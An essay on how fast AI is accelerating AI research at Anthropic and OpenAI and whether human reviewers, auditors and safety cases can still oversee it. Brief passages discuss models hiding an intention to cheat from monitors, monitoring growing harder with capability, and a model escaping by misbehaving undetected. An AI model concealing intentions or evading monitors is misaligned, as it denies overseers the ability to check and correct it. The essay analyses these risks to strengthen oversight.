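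Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets such claims more strictly. If AI made staff four times as productive, Anthropic should be indifferent between keeping its AI assistance and having employees who, without AI, could do four hours of work in every hour, including thinking, writing and attending meetings. According to the post, such a gain is very unlikely. By this standard, a 12-fold gain would be even more extraordinary.

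Code output is a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this increase, Thomas Kwa of METR found that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could achieve (Kwa 2026).

As an illustration, if research output is the square root of code multiplied by everything else, then eight times as much code, with everything else unchanged, gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. But Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. If AI writes eight lines where a person would have written four, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and research output in this example only doubles. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and no one else had checked the mathematics.

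### How the companies measure automation

Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, where the company's central estimate of the speedup factor was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

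METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", though both can describe nearly the same number. It also judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. This may be consistent with METR's later findings, because if research sped up by a factor of 2 and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would account for a factor of 1.8.

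Anthropic's safety policy uses the pace of research as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the November assessment. She thought Anthropic had already passed the point its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

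A threshold near two is hard to apply when the best available measurement has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic can wait for better data, but measuring a trend takes months, and research continues in the meantime. If a policy is meant to make people more cautious as research accelerates, acting when the threshold lies within the range of plausible estimates would be safer than waiting until every estimate exceeds it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress, including where the company stands against its policy.

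In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to classify the work, so a shared blind spot could affect both the research and the classification.

The 26% of work that Claude leads in Anthropic's index looks too small to explain a doubling of the overall pace. If Claude instantly did the work that used to take 26% of all research time, and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The rest of the acceleration must come largely from help with work that people still lead, as the staff told METR. The comparison is rough because a quarter of the work in the index may not take a quarter of the time, but it shows why the share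 of research that AI leads is a poor measure of how much research has sped up.

OpenAI reported a milestone rather than a percentage. On 6 September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had achieved an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene.

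AI can also reach this milestone while still needing a good deal of human work. Suppose a task used to take a researcher 24 hours, and AI now does it with two hours of human help. The researcher can complete 12 times as many such tasks, even if every one needs an intervention. If each intervention took 12 hours, the gain would be only twofold. The speedup therefore depends on how long interventions take as well as how often they are needed. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher, rather than an intern, by March 2028.

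### Engineering without research judgement

The clearest evidence that people still contribute something important comes from a small test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026). The team gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents completed all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the unpublished papers rejected both of the papers the agents produced. The team repeated one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

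The same Claude model did much better in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, where people had already chosen the benchmarks. In open-ended research, someone also has to decide whether a result answers the question and whether the question was worth asking. The contrast supports the view, held by some researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, that good judgement will be harder to automate than running experiments.

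Two papers are too few to estimate how often research done by AI fails, and people who have worked on a question for months may be demanding judges of someone else's answer. The test also tried to remove people from most of the process, whereas METR measured what happens when researchers use AI and discard its bad work themselves. A researcher who can get the engineering for ten ideas done overnight may make much faster progress even if nine of the results are worthless. AI could therefore fail at autonomous research and still double the speed of research that people direct.

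The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical about the speed itself. In his September essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he argued that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an explosion. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as essentially flat, even though models were still improving on many benchmarks. METR's later assessment is evidence that AI assistance has a substantial effect, but it covers well-specified tasks, so it does not really answer his objection that benchmark gains may not carry over to the research that would drive an explosion.

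AI can speed up research a lot without creating a strong feedback loop. If a new programming tool doubles everyone's speed but later versions add nothing, research continues at twice the old pace without accelerating further.

Cunningham and his co-authors define self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration that occurs without growth in outside inputs. METR's finding about training compute is weaker, because it rules out only an increase in compute's growth rate. If Anthropic's stock of chips had stopped growing in October 2025, its models might have improved much less, however helpful Claude was. The acceleration at Anthropic has therefore not yet been shown to be self-sustaining.

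### From twofold to tenfold

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not very confident in this view, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks. The finding does not cover whether the time people spend choosing, checking and approving work will become the main bottleneck.

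Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures. Todd concluded that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might have almost fully automated it by the end of that year. But the first quarter of the work may be the easiest to hand over. Even if the automated share rises as predicted, the effect on speed depends on how long the remaining human work takes.

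A doubling is compatible with very different futures. Suppose, for simplicity, that the pace of research rose smoothly from its old level in October 2025 to twice that level in October 2026:

| How the pace develops from then on | Pace in October 2027 | Tenfold pace reached |
|---|---|---|
| It stays where it is | 2 times the old pace | Never |
| It rises by the same amount every year | 3 times | October 2034 |
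| It doubles every year | 4 times | Early 2029 |
| Each doubling of capability takes the same percentage less time than the one before | Beyond any limit | August 2027 |

The last row follows the pattern in Chan and colleagues' calculation for AI research after full automation. In reality, training times and the supply of chips would keep the pace finite. In October 2026, knowing only that the pace has doubled would not be enough to distinguish the four paths, but one more year of data would help.

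Uncertainty about the starting point widens the range further. METR considers it plausible that the pace rose only 1.3-fold in the first year, and also that it tripled. It would reach ten times the old level in 2034 if it kept growing by 30% a year, or in late 2027 if it kept tripling every year.

The doubling counts partly against the view that required human steps prevent an explosion, because progress has accelerated while people have remained involved in most of the research. But a limit to the speed-up would show only when research approached it. In the example where AI doesn't affect 45% of the time, research could never become more than 2.2 times as fast, so a company could double its pace and then find that even perfect AI systems added little. The unaffected share would have to fall from 45% to less than 2% for research to become ten times as fast with assistants that speed up the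 other work 12-fold.

The speedup at Anthropic is weaker support for Drexler's view that people can stay outside the loop than it might seem. Anthropic's researchers were still taking part in the work, with AI assistance, so the result doesn't test an arrangement in which AI carries on while people only set aims and monitor. It does suggest that companies can gain a great deal of speed before they have to try that arrangement.

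Competition has not yet forced companies to remove people from the decision loop, although Anthropic was speeding up in the same weeks that its chief executive called for a slower pace. Companies have less reason to remove researchers while those researchers can still double their progress with AI assistance. The pressure to remove them would grow if the fully autonomous contributions that METR expects began to outperform assisted ones.

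The faster pace changes the case against delay less, because METR did not measure progress in medicine, and faster improvement on well-specified tasks may not bring a cure sooner. But a two-week review would cover twice as much progress as it would have at the old pace, which gives people more to examine and perhaps more reason to examine it.

People who rely on being able to interrupt AI research also have to notice how fast it is moving. In November, after an 11-week assessment by METR, outsiders learned about an acceleration that Anthropic had understated in August. At twice the old pace, 11 weeks of research makes the progress that used to take about five months. At ten times the old pace, it would make more than two years' worth, and the models METR assessed at the start would be long out of date by the end.

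## Whether the people in the loop can still judge what they approve

The people who approve each step of a laboratory's research can fall behind it, just as outside assessors can. A committee may keep the right to reject a new model but no longer understand the work well enough to know when it should. In September 2026, OpenAI warned that if AI improved itself without sufficient safeguards, it could advance faster than people can understand or supervise, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. If that happened, people would still be in the loop, and their approval might still slow the research but would no longer make it much safer.

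### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for example by checking an AI system's results for errors. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much people achieve. By this definition, someone who approves a change without understanding it has not overseen it, so a company can require human approval at every step and still have a wide gap. A company can also have enough experts and good monitoring tools but not use them because checking takes time and money.

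Automation can also help people judge the work they approve. If AI systems take over routine coding, researchers have more time to check results, and AI tools can help them. AI systems also leave far more detailed records of their work than people do, and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that employees would not accept. More capable systems may also make fewer mistakes and so need less checking.

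But automation can also widen the gap. Besides eroding researchers' expertise, it may lead a company to employ fewer of them. AI may produce results that people find hard to follow, perhaps because of unfamiliar mathematics. Automated researchers also produce more code, experiments and decisions that need checking, and faster progress raises the stakes of each decision.

The gap between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets can widen even while oversight improves. Suppose a week's research needs 100 hours of careful checking and people do 80. If AI tools let the same people do the equivalent of 160 hours, but the research now needs 300, the gap has grown from 20 hours to 140. Chan, Padarath and colleagues focus on changes in this gap and don't say how much oversight is enough, because people disagree about how much speed to give up for it.

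### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now merge eight times as much code as they once did, and that Claude writes more than 80% of it. It cautions that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The increase is a better measure of how much work reviewers face, and the company says human code review has already become a bottleneck.

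Suppose a reviewer has 20 hours a week and used to receive 40 changes, which left half an hour for each. If the reviewer now receives 320 changes of the same length, each gets less than four minutes. That may be enough time to see roughly what a change does, but probably not to work out how it could fail.

The reviewer could instead read one change in eight and still spend half an hour on each. This works well when faults are common. If 16 of the 320 changes contain a serious fault, and the reviewer always recognises it, a random sample of 40 will include at least one about 89% of the time. But if only one change is dangerous, the reviewer has a one-in-eight chance of reading it. People can use sampling to judge whether the work is generally sound, but it can't justify their approval of each change.

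A company can also automate part of the review. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged into the shared codebase. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Those bugs had got past the existing checks, so the reviewer looks like a valuable addition to them. The estimate doesn't show how well it would replace human reviewers, because it leaves out the bugs that people caught.

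### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happened to review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

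By the end, the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months were making 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. He and colleagues estimate that AI use accounts for a 1.46-fold increase, based on comparing each developer before and after adopting AI, and with coworkers in the same month. They regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry because the company had many new projects and didn't limit spending on AI tools.

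Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more developers, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. People commented on about 39% of pull requests at first and 21% later, and they approved about half without comment throughout.

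Yet by these figures, people wrote comments on more changes in total than before. For every 100 changes the company used to make, it later made about 310. The number that received a written comment from a person rose from about 39 to 65, and the number without one rose from about 61 to 245. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, and most of the additional changes received silent approval, automated review or no human review. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

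Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar pattern in more than 2,000 open-source code collections from organisations that develop AI. From early 2024 to mid-2026, the median regular contributor increased the amount of code they submitted by 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Because the amount of code nearly tripled, these rates imply roughly the same number of comments as before, or slightly more. Comments are only a rough sign of attention, since better code may need fewer of them.

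Studies of open-source projects differ on how often people skip review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most of the pull requests people made with AI closed without explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merges almost nothing unreviewed. It weights projects equally, so a few very busy ones cannot dominate the result. Projects that do skip reviews seem to choose by risk. They merged 69% of AI-written tests without review, but only 25% of AI-written bug fixes. This is a sensible use of limited time if reviewers still know the code well enough to tell which changes are risky.

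### What stable error rates can hide

He et al. report that the company merged 91% of pull requests at first and 85% later, which they call essentially flat, and that the share reversing earlier changes fell slightly. If reviewers had become careless, one might instead expect the company to merge more faulty changes and then reverse more of them.

But stable rates are compatible with both sound and superficial review. Reviewers will approve most changes if they read them carefully and find them good, but also if they hardly read them. The company reverses a bad change only if somebody later notices that it is bad. Three invented cases show how the same rate can arise, with all numbers per 1,000 changes:

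| Situation | Faulty changes | Faults reviewers miss | Missed faults that people later find and reverse | Faults left in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 100 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Superficial review of better code | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Superficial review, and few people who know the code | 100 | 50 | 10 | 40 |

The company reverses 1% of changes in all three cases, but in the last one it leaves four times as many faults in its code. He and his colleagues therefore conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse. They also report that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, but they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes corrected old faults or new ones.

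Anthropic reports that for a year its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often. This could be because Claude needs less correction or because people notice fewer of its mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues point out that even frequent intervention doesn't necessarily show understanding, because someone can keep asking for another attempt until the result looks right.

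Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest measuring the gap more directly by tracing which AI-generated results turn out to have defects and how much oversight each received. A company could also have experts examine a random sample of approved changes in depth to find out how many faults reviewers miss. In the table, those experts would find 20 faults per 1,000 approved changes in the first two cases and about 50 in the third, although the company reverses the same number of changes in all three.

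### Relying on automated advice

People approve faulty work both because they lack time and because of what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly.

When an AI system is reliable, it is tempting to approve its changes without checking them. Suppose that 1% of the changes have serious faults. Someone who approves everything makes the right decision 99% of the time. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the faults, but wrongly rejects 1% of the good changes, is right only 98.8% of the time. The careful reviewer is far more useful if a single fault could do great damage, but will look slightly worse to a company that counts correct decisions.

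Bodkin and colleagues review research on how automation affects the people who supervise it. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation can make supervision harder, partly because people lose abilities they stop using. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), using AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library didn't save developers significant time on average, and it impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, all of which reviewers need. These results may not apply equally to experts working on familiar code, though in AI research even experts often face unfamiliar code.

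More encouragingly, Mosier and colleagues (1996) found in an experiment that people who felt accountable for a decision checked automated advice more thoroughly and were less prone to automation bias. A company could therefore improve its reviews by making clear who is responsible for each approval, but only if that person has enough time to check.

People also shouldn't always overrule the model. Anthropic examined 129 moments when researchers working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, and had several models suggest a next step. A Claude judge that could see how each session turned out rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model of November 2025 above the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the suggestion from its best model of April 2026 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20%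 of the time. If both situations were equally common, the judge would rate the April model's suggestion higher in about 42% of cases. Researchers would do best to follow the model only when they had gone wrong, but recognizing those cases takes judgement that they may lose by relying on the model.

Someone who cannot follow an AI system's work may still be able to follow its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If this continues, written reasoning will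 help least with the systems whose work people find hardest to check.

OpenAI therefore proposes capability thresholds that companies could pass only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. For the first threshold, the evidence would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. InfoCom reports that OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But the perplexity figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also argue that even a system that shares human intentions could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

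### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand the research they are responsible for. They argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is too difficult for experts. They consider approval meaningless if the person giving it doesn't understand the research, so in their view a laboratory that only collected signatures would not satisfy the IDAIS rule on human approval and assistance.

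In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Participants get too little notice to catch up on work they never understood. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer questions.

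The auditors expect the people responsible to thoroughly understand the design, the code and the reasons for important decisions, and to know the results well. No one person has to know everything, as long as at least one of them can explain each important aspect. The people responsible don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because often nobody in the field can.

The audit is an approval step for selected pieces of research, and a team must give an explanation to pass it. If the team fails, it must stop developing that research, and the company may not release or internally use any system that depends on it until the team has fixed the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release systems and must withdraw those already affected. Teams can appeal, and the company may not punish individuals for gaps in their knowledge.

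Because auditors can examine only a sample, they may miss a problem. If a share f of research would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

Auditors need nine audits for a 90% chance of finding a failure if the failure rate is 25%, and 45 if it is 5%. Bodkin and colleagues envisage about two audits a week in a pilot, which would allow around nine during a one-month generation like the fastest at Anthropic in 2026. With a 5% failure rate, nine audits would have only a 37% chance of finding a failure. If a generation took one week, two audits would find no failures more often than not, even with a 25% failure rate. The company would then need more auditors, or a limit on how quickly it built new models.

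Nobody has yet tested comprehension audits, and the two worked examples in Bodkin and colleagues' paper are fictional. The proposed pilot would include at least 22 audits over about three months and take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of laboratory staff's time. Failures would have no binding consequences during the pilot. The pilot's success criteria include at least 90% agreement between auditors who graded separately.

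They concede that finding no gaps in the pilot could mean either that staff understood their work or that the audits didn't detect ignorance. To help tell which, the organisers could secretly include a few teams that had deliberately accepted AI-written work without reading it. If those teams passed too, the test would be too easy.

Even a reliable audit would test only whether researchers understand their work, not whether they make wise decisions about it. A team could explain a reckless training run perfectly and still want to go ahead with it. The auditors would also question the researchers rather than the executives who approve a new model, so the executives would benefit only if they listened to the researchers who had passed.

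### Safety cases and outside reviewers

Other remedies, such as safety cases, are meant to give decision-makers better evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did.

In September 2026, OpenAI described how developers could make a safety case for training a new model. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was not sure this would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if companies fully implemented it. In November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. An internal advisory group may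 review these decisions under a board committee's oversight.

A safety case can restore some of the reviewers' ability to judge a model because the developer has to explain why it is safe. Reviewers can then concentrate on the weakest assumption, which takes much less time than reading all the code. For example, a company might argue that a training run is safe because an escape would require the model to misbehave, the monitors to miss it and the test environment to leak. If each has a 10% chance of happening and they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1%. But a model that is good at escaping may also be good at hiding its intentions. If all three tend to happen together, the chance could be as high as 10%. Reviewers who notice this can reject the argument or ask for another safeguard without understanding every detail of the model.

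A company's review committee could miss flaws in the safety cases it approves. An AI system might write hundreds of pages of plausible argument that nobody has time to challenge, and the committee's approval would then be a formality. The company could test the committee by occasionally submitting a safety case with a serious flaw and seeing whether anyone objects.

Outside evaluators can challenge the company's reasoning more independently. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit such evaluators, who should have access similar to employees'. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither company's promise includes testing whether staff understand the work. They also warn that evaluators may hesitate to criticise a company that pays them or can withdraw their access. Evaluators inside the company can still learn things that a committee reading prepared reports might not, as METR did when it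 found that Anthropic had publicly understated its acceleration.

Outside reviewers can find faults in a developer's safety evidence, as METR did in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research, based partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone.

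Yet METR agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence. Its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do research by itself in key fields, and no one had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them. Someone who merely approved the report would have reached the same conclusion without noticing that the argument for it was inadequate. The same weak argument could support a false conclusion about the next model. Anthropic planned to revise the public report in line with the review.

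However, METR published its review about three months after the model's release, so it could count the lack of reported problems in the model's favour. A committee that has to approve a model before use has no such record. If a company builds a new model every month, even evaluators may have to judge each one before there is much experience with it.

### Work that managers cannot check line by line

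Managers have long approved work that they could not fully check. The head of an aircraft manufacturer doesn't inspect every rivet, and a programmer rarely reads the machine instructions that a compiler produces. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also draw the comparison with programming languages, which let people ignore details and so write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intended. On this view, researchers who direct AI systems are only moving up another level of abstraction.

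This is a good reply as long as the manager can consult someone who understands the work. The head of the aircraft manufacturer relies on engineers who know how the parts fit together and can say when something is wrong. In AI research, the engineers may be losing that knowledge. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam saying he now "barely" looks at raw code. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore" (Anthropic). If the manager and the engineers both rely on the AI system's account of its work, neither can correct the other.

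A long track record can sometimes replace understanding. Programmers trust a compiler they have never studied because many people have used it for years and its errors are rare. If 300 similar pieces of work have all gone well, a manager can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% go seriously wrong. After ten successes, the manager can be 95% confident only that the figure is below 26%. A company that switches its AI researchers to a new model every month or two may have only a short record for each, and experience with the old model helps only as far as the new one behaves similarly.

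Managers also need to find mistakes while they can still correct them. If an AI system breaks a button on a website, customers will complain, and someone can repair it the same day. A flaw in the training of a new model may be harder to detect, and the company may have to retrain the model to remove it. By the time anyone finds the flaw, the model may have helped build its successor.

Where mistakes are especially dangerous, society often requires more than a manager's approval. Operators of American nuclear plants, for example, must pass exams before they run a reactor. American banking regulators have long issued guidance on managing the risks of financial models, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that the 2026 revision excludes generative and agentic AI because they are too new and change too fast. So even one of the most developed systems for approving complex models offers little help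 with generative and agentic AI.

The comparison with ordinary management is strongest for routine code, which people can test, monitor and easily replace. It is weaker for the decision to train a more capable successor. A committee need not read all the code behind that decision, but someone it trusts should be able to explain, without an AI system's help, what the training run will change and how people would know if it went wrong.
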